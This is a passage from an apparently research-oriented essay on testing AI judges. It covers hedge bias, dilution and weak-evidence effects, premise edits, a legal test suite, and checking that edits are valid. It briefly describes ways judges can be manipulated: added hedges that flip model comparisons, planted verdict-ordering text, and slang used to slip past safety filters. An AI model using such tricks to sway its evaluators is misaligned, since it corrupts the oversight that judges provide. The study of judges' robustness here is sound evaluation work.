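| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

All four judges did worse on right answers with a hedge and better on wrong ones, which means that they had become readier to say "incorrect" whatever the answer. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude that hedges made the judges more accurate. (For a fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, the main table of results seems to have the columns for right and wrong answers swapped. According to the breakdown by dataset, its accuracy on right answers fell by about 3 points.)

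Nine people did the same task on 100 of the items, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that people had no trouble ignoring the hedge when they could see the reference answer.

But some expressions in the benchmark can do more than hedge. "Seems unlikely" can deny the answer it is attached to, and "I don't know" can withdraw it. A judge who rejects "It seems unlikely that the answer is Paris" may have understood the sentence correctly. Lee and colleagues checked the edited answers for naturalness and correctness, but a cleaner test would analyse these phrases separately from hedges like "I'm not sure, but".

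In the second task, judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one without a reference answer. When neither contained a hedge, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when only the right answer had a hedge and rose to 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%.

Such shifts can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the older GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won 22.8% of comparisons.

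Lee and colleagues also tried warning Llama-3-70B that the expressions might be deceptive and, separately, having it reason step by step. Their figures are mixed, although they conclude that both methods helped. Step-by-step reasoning cut the loss in the second task from 16.5 to 7.7 points when only the right answer had a hedge, but it increased the loss on right answers in the first task from 3.0 to 13.6 points.

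A similar bias has turned up in more recent models than the judges in EMBER. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers to help train other models. The researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer had the hedge. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it.

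Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but they preferred hedged answers on questions where they ranked the plain answers wrongly. This is closer to how a good judge would use a hedge.

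Training a model on biased scores can teach it to stop hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers may make this worse, because hedges add length. Its experiments did not directly test whether reward models came to rely more on stated confidence. Capping the length of critiques, as Kenton and colleagues did, could have the same side effect.

### When a judge may hold a hedge against an answer

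In EMBER's first task, a judge is wrong to mark down a correct answer because it is hedged. The judge has the reference answer, so the doubt an answer expresses isn't evidence about whether it matches the reference. The judge can still mark an answer down for a phrase that changes or withdraws it.

The second task is less clear, because a judge who doesn't know the answer can treat the hedge as evidence. Suppose a speaker hedges 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A hedge then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and its absence has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. The due shift for adding a hedge to a plain answer is therefore −4.3 decibans. A judge who gave the plain answer a credence of 0.8 should lower that to 0.60 and still accept the answer. A judge who gave it 0.7 should lower that to 0.47 and reject the answer, even if it is right.

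Lee and colleagues added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so in their benchmark a hedge was no evidence of which answer was right. They did not tell the judges this. Some of the lost accuracy in the second task may therefore come from judges treating hedges as a sign that an answer is wrong, a rule that works elsewhere, but the results don't show how much.

How well the rule works depends on the speaker, and it may work poorly for AI speakers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that language models hedge too little and use hedging words inconsistently. In one study it covers, models explained their reasoning and stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good the explanation was. If how firmly a model speaks is unrelated to whether it is right, the ratios above are all close to 1 and the judge should ignore its hedges. A tester can measure this by counting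 how often the speaker hedges its right and wrong answers on questions with known answers. The speaker tested has to be the same kind that the judge will face.

Judges sometimes have to say how *good* an answer is, as well as whether it is true. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of doing the task should rank answers in this order, from best to worst:

1. right and direct
2. right but hedged
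3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

On this view, a judge may take a few marks off a correct answer for needless doubt, since a direct answer is more useful. The deduction is too large if it lets a wrong answer win. The ranking depends on the judge being able to tell which answers are right, so it doesn't settle what a less capable judge should do.

Discouraging hedges can also be a sensible way to train a model. A debater who hedges every sentence is hard to prove wrong, and may learn to do it for that reason. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a penalty for this habit in training image-captioning models. The penalty multiplies the model's reward by exp(−c × n), where n is the number of hedges beyond a free allowance and c sets the severity. A typical caption of 150–300 words gets one to three free hedges. If c were 0.2, three hedges over the allowance would cut the reward by 45%.

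Such a penalty concerns the debater's habits, so it should affect the debater's reward but not the judge's credence in the claim. It also depends on identifying hedges correctly, and *ClaimDiff-RL* counts them by matching the text against a fixed list of patterns. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* explains why word lists can mislead. When a biologist writes that a missing protein "indicates" that some gene is necessary, the word is a hedge. But the sentence "Each empty cell indicates that the query was not used" just explains how to read a table. A program that deleted or penalised every "indicates" would treat the two sentences alike, and so would a tester who used the same list to create edits.

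## Adding or removing a premise

Deleting a premise removes evidence, so the judge's credence should usually change, by an amount that depends on how the premise interacts with the rest of the debate. The effect of adding a premise is harder to predict, because the judge can also learn something about the debater from the choice to include it.

### Deletions in the solvent case

The table shows the credence a rational judge should have after each deletion from the full debate, for the judge who starts at even odds and for the sceptic who starts at odds of 0.4 to 1.

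| Debate | Due shift (decibans) | Credence from even odds | Credence of the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Without the records | −6.0 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Without the timing | −1.8 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Without B's objection | +3.0 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.5, losing the records should reverse both verdicts, and losing the timing should reverse only the sceptic's.

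A premise is decisive if deleting it reverses the verdict. For the judge who starts at even odds, the records are decisive only because B has objected. If B never mentions age, deleting the records lowers that judge's odds from 6 to 1.5, and a credence of 0.60 still favours A. The records also stop being decisive if A has other good evidence. If A adds independent records from a second factory, again with a ratio of 4, the full odds are 12. Deleting the original records then lowers the odds to 3, so A still wins.

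The shift should be −6.0 decibans each time, and only the judge's distance from the threshold varies. So if a tester asks annotators to mark the "key premise" of A's speech without showing them B's speech, the tester can't use their answers to predict which verdicts should change.

A tester who deletes text should also delete whatever depends on it. If the tester deletes B's objection about age but leaves A's answer, the judge can work out the objection from the answer.

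### Independent, linked and redundant premises

The records kept the same weight in every version because the items in the solvent case are independent by stipulation. Other premises gain or lose weight depending on the other premises in the argument.

Suppose A says, "Blood tests found compound X in the workers who fell ill", and then, "The body makes compound X after breathing this solvent." These premises are linked, since each needs the other. A judge who has never heard of compound X learns almost nothing from the test results alone, and the fact about the body is no use without them.

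Now suppose A cites the factory's records and also a newspaper article that takes all its figures from those records. Either source alone would inform the judge, but once the judge has one, the other adds nothing.

| How two premises combine | Ratio of each alone | Ratio of both | Due shift for deleting one | Due shift for deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 16 | −6.0 | −12.0 |
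| Linked | 1 | 4 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Redundant | 4 | 4 | 0 | −6.0 |

A tester who deletes one premise at a time and adds up the shifts gets the right total only for independent premises. The linked pair would seem to supply 12 decibans when it supplies 6, and the redundant pair would seem to supply none. Deleting each premise alone and then both together avoids this error. Many real pairs fall between independent and redundant. For example, two studies that share half their workers might each have a ratio of 4 and a joint ratio of 8. Deleting one should then shift the verdict by 3.0 decibans.

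How much the verdict should change also depends on what the judge knows. A judge who already knows how the body makes compound X can fill in the missing step, so deleting A's explanation should not change that judge's verdict.

Criminal law has many linked premises. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) translated Chinese criminal statutes into conditions that a computer program can check. In their scheme, a clause applies only if the defendant's act, state of mind and resulting harm all fit it, the act caused the harm, and no exception applies. If a tester deletes the fact that the defendant acted intentionally, a clause that requires intent no longer applies, however strong the evidence of harm.

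Some of the conditions are thresholds. In a simplified version of the article on drug trafficking, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine with no serious circumstances carries at most three years in prison, while 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. So changing 2 grams to 9 should not change the sentencing range, but changing 9 to 10 should raise it.

### Additions that say nothing relevant

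Adding a sentence such as "The factory has two gates" should not change a judge's verdict on whether the solvent harmed anyone, but irrelevant details can affect people's judgments. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a dilution effect, in which people made less extreme predictions when given uninformative details along with informative ones than when given the informative ones alone.

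The psychologist James Shanteau had found something similar in 1975 with coloured beads. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. One box was 70% white and 30% red, and the other was the reverse. If the boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads make the odds on the mostly white box

(0.7/0.3)² = 5.4

which is a probability of 0.84. One white bead and one red bead are together equally probable from either box, so a mixed pair has a likelihood ratio of 1. In the experiment, two white beads came first and then two mixed pairs. The average estimate for the mostly white box was 69.3% after the white beads, 64.0% after one mixed pair and 60.6% after both. People made too little of the white beads and then gave up some of what they had correctly inferred.

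A judge could make this mistake by averaging the items' weights instead of adding them. The records are worth 6.0 decibans and the gates 0, so averaging gives A's case only 3.0 decibans, when the sum is 6.0.

In conversation, though, people usually mention things because they are relevant. In 1996 Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger asked whether dilution is a bias or a reasonable inference from being told something. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people good or bad information about a product, with or without uninformative details. The details diluted people's judgements, except when the researchers cast doubt on whether the usual rules of conversation applied.

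In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for the conversational explanation. Igou's reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), answered the criticisms and argued that Kemmelmeier's alternative, motivational explanation also had limits. The conversational explanation doesn't fit the beads easily, because nobody chose which colours to draw. But the beads aren't quite like the factory gates, because a red bead is evidence on its own and only the pair is neutral.

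The original details may not have been neutral either. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that these details made the person described a worse fit for the category the prediction depended on. In two experiments, they found that the effect of such details depended on how typical the details were of the category.

Testers who pad an argument risk adding information that affects its conclusion. For example, "Most of the exposed workers cycled to work" seems irrelevant, but it suggests that the workers were fit, which makes age a less likely explanation of their illness.

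A tester could look for dilution by adding the same neutral sentence to A's speech in some debates and to B's in others. If dilution occurs, the sentence should weaken whichever side it is added to. Judges who know that a program inserted the sentence at random have no reason to change their verdicts because of it.

### When a weak argument backfires

A judge who believes that A chose to mention the gates might wonder whether A had anything better to say. A relevant but weak argument can raise the same suspicion.

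Suppose a job reference says only, "James has very good handwriting." The reader will probably infer that the referee could find nothing better to praise. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports that Harris, Corner and Hahn modelled this inference in 2013 and called it faint praise. The inference makes sense only if the referee knows James well enough to know of any better qualities, so the same sentence from a stranger who had seen only a handwritten letter would not count against him.

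The weak evidence effect is the more general finding that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe the claim less. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman studied it in 2011. One explanation is that a judge given a single weak reason fails to think of other reasons for the same conclusion, which would be a mistake. Barnett and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the judge may be reasoning well. If a speaker would have used the strongest evidence available, weak evidence suggests that nothing stronger exists.

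One test of this used a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each may show the judge one stick.

The game is simple enough that we can calculate what the judge should believe. Assume each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9, independently of the others. Before seeing a stick, the judge should assign a probability of 0.47 to the average being above 5 inches and 0.07 to it being exactly 5. The contestant who wants "longer" then shows a stick.

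| Length shown | Credence in "longer" if the stick was picked at random | Credence in "longer" if it was the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A 6-inch stick is slightly above average, so if it was picked at random, it is evidence for "longer". But if it was the longest, none of the others exceeds 6 inches. Of the 4,651 possible sets whose longest stick is 6 inches, only 126 (about 3%) have an average above 5.

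Before acting as judges, the experiment's 723 participants looked at an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show first. About two-thirds expected the strongest. When these participants saw weak evidence (a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer", or a 4-inch one from the contestant who wanted "shorter"), their average belief in that contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The average was 50.1 among those who had expected weaker evidence first.

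So the argument backfired only among people who had a reason to hold it against the speaker. If their assumptions were roughly the assumptions in the table, they should have moved much further than 34.7. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people's expectations, and they acknowledge that the two groups might therefore have differed in some other way, such as how attentive they were. Their comparison of formal models also favours their explanation, but only narrowly over one in which evidence must reach a minimum strength before it counts in a claim's favour.

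### The calculation for a debate

The Stick Contest forces each contestant to show something. A debater can also stay silent, which changes the calculation.

Suppose A looks for one more item to add to the solvent case. The strongest would be blood tests that show the solvent in the sick workers, which A would find with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A weaker item is a worker who recalls feeling dizzy near the tanks. A would find one with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Assume that, given whether the claim is true, the two items are independent of each other and of everything else in the debate. A has room for only one item and always uses the blood tests if they are available.

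Taken by itself, the dizzy worker has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, which slightly favours A. But A mentions the worker only when there are no blood tests to cite. The probabilities of hearing about the worker are therefore:

- if the claim is true, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- if the claim is false, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The ratio is 0.32/0.54, or 0.59, which is −2.3 decibans. If the judge previously had no reason to think that A had looked for more evidence, A's silence was not evidence either way, and adding the dizzy worker should lower the judge's credence from 0.75 to 0.64. The sceptic's credence should fall from 0.55 to 0.42, and the sceptic should find for B.

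If the judge knew all along that A had looked, the same addition should *raise* the judge's credence. Before the addition, A's silence would have meant that A had found neither item. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so the silence should already have lowered the judge's credence to 0.40. Adding the dizzy worker should raise it to 0.64, a due shift of +4.3 decibans.

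With these numbers, the shift the judge should make changes sign when the judge initially thinks there is about a 75% chance that A has looked. A tester studying weak additions therefore has to tell the judge, in both versions, whether A searched for more evidence and how A chose what to include. The same goes for deletions. If the judge knows that A would have cited any favourable records, deleting them leaves a suspicious gap, much like an unanswered objection, and the judge's credence should fall below 0.43.

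Weak evidence can count against a claim even when no one is trying to persuade anyone. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers who try to photograph animals rumoured to live in a nearby forest and put the successful photographs in a museum. If the museum has many blurry photographs of one animal and no clear ones, the villagers have evidently looked hard for it and would probably have a clear photograph by now if it existed. That animal may therefore be less likely to exist than one with no photographs, which perhaps nobody looked for.

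Chikina and Pegden prove a version of this for scientific studies. Suppose a weak study gives a positive result 20% of the time if a claim is true and 5% if it is false. A positive result is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which is enough to raise the claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If researchers ran five such studies and published only the positive ones, learning that at least one was positive would raise the probability only to 0.43.

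Now suppose that researchers can also run strong studies, which give positive results 90% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. The more interesting a claim is, the more studies of both kinds it attracts. Each published weak result then suggests that the claim is true, but also that it attracts enough interest that someone should have published a strong positive result by now if it were true. If interest varies enough between claims, the second effect outweighs the first, and every extra weak result makes the claim less likely. In their main model, where interest is the average number of strong studies that a claim attracts, the variance of interest must be more than about 3.5 times its mean for this to happen at these error rates.

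The villagers' problem could also arise in a debate between AI systems. A debater that can quickly draft and discard hundreds of arguments has probably searched hard for strong ones, so a judge who knows this has some reason to be suspicious of a long list of weak ones. A tester can check whether judges reason this way by telling some of them that A picked the extra argument and others that a program picked it at random from A's notes. A weak but favourable argument should lower a judge's credence only in the first group. If it lowers credence in both, dilution is a more likely explanation.

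### A legal test suite

Chen, Cai and colleagues built a legal test suite by adding to or otherwise changing the facts of criminal cases. The judge is an AI model that reads a case and names the statutes that apply. Some edits should change its answer, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, while others should not, such as changing the defendant's gender or adding an irrelevant expert opinion. The researchers constructed 8,000 short cases in pairs, and each pair comes with the correct statutes before and after the edit.

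They used the suite to test their own system, LexGuard. It has one model extract facts for the prosecution and another for the defence, then uses a logic program to check which statutes fit those facts. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone and as part of LexGuard:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct statutes, where the edit should change them | 0.74 | 0.84 |
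| Exactly the correct statutes after such an edit | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Same answer after the addition of misleading text | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after this addition | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The definition of "change alignment", the measure in the first row, is inconsistent. The formula in the main text counts *any* change of answer as a success, so a model that switched from theft to arson would get full credit when the right answer was fraud. A judge that changed its answers at random would also score well. According to the appendix, however, the measure is an average score on edits that should change the answer, and the researchers scored answers against the updated statutes. The reported figures therefore seem to measure correct answers, which is more useful to know.

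The results for edits that should change the answer don't isolate the effect of a single premise. One example record adds a go-between, a motive and a surrender to the police at once, so a new answer wouldn't show which addition had affected the model's answer. Even in the category called "noise", the correct statutes changed in 55% of cases.

The results for edits that should not change the answer cover only misleading text added to the end of a case, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a certain verdict. They don't show how the models respond to a defendant's gender or to a harmless detail. The breakdown for LexGuard has only 30 to 38 pairs for each kind of text in each dataset, and the system got few of these right before the text was added. One attack with a reported success rate of 100% seems to have had only three correct answers to overturn. Cases in the two source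 datasets also involve about five statutes on average, so the answer can change because the model adds or drops one. Without a baseline from repeated runs on the same text, we can't tell how many of the changed answers are noise.

LexGuard's logic program checks statutes only against the facts it receives. In the worked example, the police arrested a man with previous drug-related detentions. The prosecution's model added two premises that were not in the case description, that he had earlier convictions and that he surrendered voluntarily. The program then approved one statute that increases sentences for repeat offenders and another that reduces them for people who turn themselves in.

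### Uninformative or excluded by rule

The suite counts "prior unrelated behaviour" among the things that should not change a judge's answer. Such behaviour can still be evidence, since someone who has done similar things before may well be more likely to have done this one. But the law can require a judge to ignore it when reaching a verdict, so that people answer only for what the prosecution has proved. Elsewhere, the suite counts repeat offending as a fact that should change the answer, because a statute makes it relevant to the sentence.

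"Irrelevant" can therefore mean that a fact is uninformative or that a rule excludes it. The factory gates are uninformative. Suppose instead that the company had poisoned workers at another site ten years earlier, and that this is three times as probable if the solvent claim is true as if it is false. A judge free to use every fact should raise the odds from 3 to 9, which raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. A judge barred from using past conduct should stay at 0.75, and one who moves to 0.90 anyway has weighed the evidence correctly but broken the rule.

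Testing whether a judge can follow a rule to disregard a fact requires three versions of the case: one without the fact, one with the fact but no rule, and one with both. A judge who changes the verdict only in the second version has understood the fact and set it aside in the third. If the verdict is the same in all three, the judge may just have missed the fact.

LexGuard leaves attributes such as gender and wealth out of the conditions that its logic program checks. But the language models that extract the facts still read the whole case, so this protects only the last stage. In an ordinary debate about a factual question, usually no rule excludes such attributes, and the judge should use every informative fact. A tester who applied the legal suite's labels there would mark some good reasoning as biased.

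### Explaining what a text means

An addition can leave the correct answer unchanged and still give the judge a good reason to change the verdict. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, studied AI judges that decide whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. One of their examples is a request about "alky" under a policy that bans talk of alcohol. The judge may not know that "alky" is slang for alcohol that people use to get past filters. Adding the definition doesn't change whether the request breaks the policy, but it lets the judge see that it does. The request and the definition are linked premises for this judge, though the definition would be redundant for a judge who already knew the word.

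The researchers had people write 194 English requests, each mentioning slang or events from after July 2024, around when the training data of many of the judges ended. Thirteen AI judges classified the requests as safe or unsafe with no explanation of the slang or events, with the right explanation, and with one that belonged to another request. The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones.) The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for one OpenAI model to a slight loss for Alibaba's Qwen3.

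F1 can stay level while a judge's verdicts change, if some become right and others become wrong. Alloula and colleagues found that a wrong explanation caused no notable drop in F1, and they take this as a sign that judges can ignore irrelevant text. But they also measured sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change, and the judges most sensitive to relevant explanations tended to be the most sensitive to irrelevant ones too. Some of these judges may therefore be unstable rather than good at ignoring irrelevant text.

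The judges also changed more of their verdicts on requests with rarer words. In a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations didn't consistently help, probably because most of the judges already understood the local references. A low rate of changed verdicts on this set doesn't show that the judges ignored the explanations, since explaining something a judge already knows shouldn't change its verdict.

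Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy as well, for instance by making all mention of sexual content unsafe and all mention of self-harm safe. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts under the new policies, when they should have changed more than 15%. They changed more than twice as many when the two categories were called "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions. Most also did well with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges seem to have understood the new policies but struggled to apply them where they conflicted with what training had taught them to call safe. An AI judge told to ignore a fact could fail in the same way, so a tester should first try the instruction on cases where the fact would otherwise clearly change the verdict.

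## Checking that each edit did what was intended

The due shifts worked out so far apply only if the tester makes the intended edit and no other. This is hard to guarantee, especially when a language model writes hundreds of edits.

### Five steps, in order

1. Write the edit, and record in advance whether the judge's credence should rise, fall or stay the same.
2. Check the edited text mechanically for changes that nobody intended.
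3. Show both versions to readers who don't know which is the original, and ask whether one makes a stronger case and, if so, which.
4. Drop any kind of edit on which the readers disagree too often.
5. Only then show the edits to the judge.

Recording the prediction before seeing the verdicts stops the tester from explaining away an unexpected result by deciding that the edit must have changed the argument.

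A program that compares the original and edited texts can catch the crudest failures, such as an edit that was never made. It can also check that names and numbers are the same and that the length has hardly changed. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to put errors into good answers. The model sometimes made a different change from the one requested, and sometimes explained the right change but didn't make it.

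The readers in the third step should know whatever the judge will know, including who is speaking and why. The tester should mix neutral edits with edits that matter, because readers who see only neutral ones will soon answer "no difference" without reading.

The right questions for the readers depend on what the judge has to decide. Doddapaneni and colleagues treat spelling mistakes as damage that should lower an answer's score. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) uses spelling mistakes as neutral edits. Both choices make sense, because the first test covers writing quality and the second covers whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results.

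Dropping a kind of edit can waste a lot of work. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, recoloured objects in photographs to test AI judges that read images. They decided beforehand that at least 95% of the edits had to be valid. After seven rounds of improvements, only 70% were, so they left the photographs out of their results. In 16 of the 30 failures, the new colour was too hard to see.

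### Circular validation

Suppose a tester removes a necessary hedge from each of 100 scientific claims, and an AI model detects the difference in only 20. If the tester uses the same model to check which edits are real changes, the check will pass those 20 and reject the other 80. When the tester then uses the model as the judge, it will detect all 20 remaining edits, so its measured sensitivity will be 100% when it should be 20%.

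Neutral edits have the same problem. If the model wrongly changes its verdict on 10 of 100 harmless rewordings, it will reject those 10 as changes of meaning when it checks the edits, and then get a perfect invariance score on the other 90.

Chen and colleagues had this problem when preparing their test of whether AI judges notice exaggerated scientific claims. In an early version, they used an edit only if a model classified it as making the claim go further. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer, each time with a note that there was a change but that it didn't matter.

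The researchers then gave this decision to people and merely recorded the model's opinion. It noticed 24.1% of 957 edits that made a claim cover more, and 8.8% of 794 edits that made a claim firmer. (According to one description of the final procedure, the model still had to name the kind of change that the researchers had requested, which would leave part of the filter in place.)

Having people check the edits doesn't help if they make the same mistake as the judge. For example, readers who don't consider how many workers handled the solvent may see no difference between A's first premise and "Records suggest that most workers who fell ill had been exposed." The tester will then pass a judge who makes the same mistake and fail a judge who correctly becomes less confident.

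Readers can all make the same mistake even when they don't know which version is the original, and a high rate of agreement won't expose it. A better safeguard is to include some edits for which the tester has calculated how much the verdict should shift, and count how often readers get those right. It also helps to give readers advantages the judge lacks, such as the number of exposed workers and time to do the arithmetic.

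### How three annotators checked 478 edits

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed example of the whole procedure. Their judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Four kinds of edit widened a claim's coverage, three made the claim firmer, and five were supposed to be neutral.

One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from a third. An edit had to keep the facts and style of the original and stay within 10% of its length. These checks removed 24.2% of the candidate edits, mostly because of length.

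Three paid annotators then labelled all 478 remaining edits without seeing one another's answers. They saw the two sentences in random order with the evidence, and said whether the first claimed more than the evidence supported, the second did, neither did, or they couldn't tell. They also had to quote the words that went too far, which makes it possible to see what a disagreement is about. (The researchers' software at first rejected some correct answers because an annotator had typed a plain hyphen where the source had a special one.)

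The researchers measured agreement as the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer. Three annotators form three pairs, so a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. Before collecting any labels, they decided to drop every kind of edit that averaged below 0.75. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a kind of edit is kept even if the annotators split two to one on three of every eight items and are unanimous on the rest.

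The annotators' overall agreement was 0.852, but agreement doesn't show that an edit worked, because annotators can agree that it failed. Some edits turned a single observation into a general fact, as when "fell ill" becomes "fall ill". Agreement on these was also 0.852, yet only 26 of the 45 were usable, because the annotators often agreed that nothing had changed. In total, 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim were kept, as were 96 of the 190 meant to be neutral.

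Most of the lost neutral edits were of two kinds, both of which made a sentence longer. Annotator agreement was 0.689 for edits that used wordier phrasing. It was only 0.404 for edits that added a clause restating something already in the sentence, which means the annotators were unanimous on roughly one item in ten.

One problem was that the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", "in practice" and "as is often observed", each of which adds a claim. A well-known finding, for example, has presumably convinced other people, and the evidence given to the annotators didn't show that it had. Most of the annotators thought the padding had changed how much was claimed in 31 of the first batch of 46 padded sentences.

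Rewriting the instructions three times didn't stop the model from using hedges and similar phrases. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list brought the number down to 5 out of 46. A word list is a crude way to recognise these phrases, but a false alarm does little harm here because the tester loses only one candidate.

The annotators still disagreed. One thought that explaining a term usually changed the claim, and marked 32 of the 46 new sentences as changing it, while the other two marked almost none. The instructions hadn't covered this. Chen and colleagues later ruled that a gloss such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" doesn't change what a claim covers, but they excluded both kinds of edit instead of relabelling them. That seems wise, because a reader could well take this gloss to mean that the claim is only about artificial aerosols.

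These exclusions leave no neutral edits that test whether a judge favours longer text, so the results can't show whether these judges have the weakness that spoiled Kenton and colleagues' early training runs.

### What seven AI judges did

The researchers set the cut-off on each judge's graded scores so that the judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts after neutral edits. At these cut-offs, the judges kept an average of 94.5% of their verdicts when they should have, and changed only 31.9% when they should have. (Neither figure means much without the other.)

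| Kind of edit | Agreement | Edits kept | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wider coverage** | | | |
| Strengthen a quantifier | 0.96 | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 0.97 | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | 0.85 | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 0.86 | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| **Greater firmness** | | | |
| Remove a condition | 0.87 | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
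| Add an intensifier | 0.95 | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 0.85 | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |
| **Neutral** | | | |
| Reorder the clauses | 0.97 | 22 of 23 | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | 0.98 | 54 of 55 | 5.3% |
| Change the layout | 1.00 | 20 of 20 | 2.9% |
| Use wordier phrasing | 0.69 | Dropped | |
| Add a clause that restates something | 0.40 | Dropped | |

The judges responded to 21% of removed hedges, and to strengthened quantifiers more than twice as often. The 21% may be too high, because neutral edits changed about 5% of verdicts and some of the responses to hedges could be similar noise.

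All seven judges were more sensitive to coverage than to firmness, though for one of them the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a difference because a sentence still reads well after someone removes a hedge or a condition, and nothing in it marks what has gone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also missed most of the added intensifiers, such as "substantially", which are visible in the text, and they noticed removed conditions more often than two of the kinds of edit that widen coverage. The average difference was 12.1 points, against a prediction of 33, and only just above the 10 points below which the researchers had promised to call their hypothesis refuted.

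The judges also varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that should have changed it, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3%. But when Haiku graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time, so part of its lead may come from inconsistent grading.

The study is a preprint, and most of its judges are small, cheap models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small, so larger models may do better. The study also tests only one kind of judgement, and a model that overlooks exaggeration may still be good at deciding which of two debaters is right.

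Chen and colleagues' paper also describes some results that it doesn't have. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to be accurate made their summaries broader. The abstract and conclusion explain this by stating that a request for accuracy has opposite effects on coverage and firmness. But the body of the paper says the researchers didn't measure these effects, and an appendix lists the figures (−0.09 for coverage and +0.14 for firmness) as predictions. The explanation may be right, but it is still a hypothesis. The conclusion also refers to tests of judges that vote repeatedly or in groups, which the appendix lists as not yet run.

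### Earlier tests of sensitivity

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only a study of judges that read images had measured whether AI judges change their verdicts when they should. They claim to be the first to test, on text, both whether judges change their verdicts when they should and whether they otherwise keep them.

At least three earlier studies did something very similar. Doddapaneni and colleagues produced 2,400 edited answers, of which 1,884 contained an added fault and 516 were meant to deserve the same score as the original. Students compared the faulty answers with the originals and kept an edit as a fault only if it should logically lower the score. The five AI evaluators tested in the study missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average.

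Dycke and Gurevych edited nearly 150 research papers so that a conclusion no longer followed from the results. For example, they turned a correlation into a claim about causes, or deleted the conditions on a finding. They also made neutral versions with different spelling, layout or grammar. The faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote. This result depends partly on how accurately a model checked that each edited paper met the requirements. If the model approved edits that left the logic intact, the reviews of those papers should not have changed.

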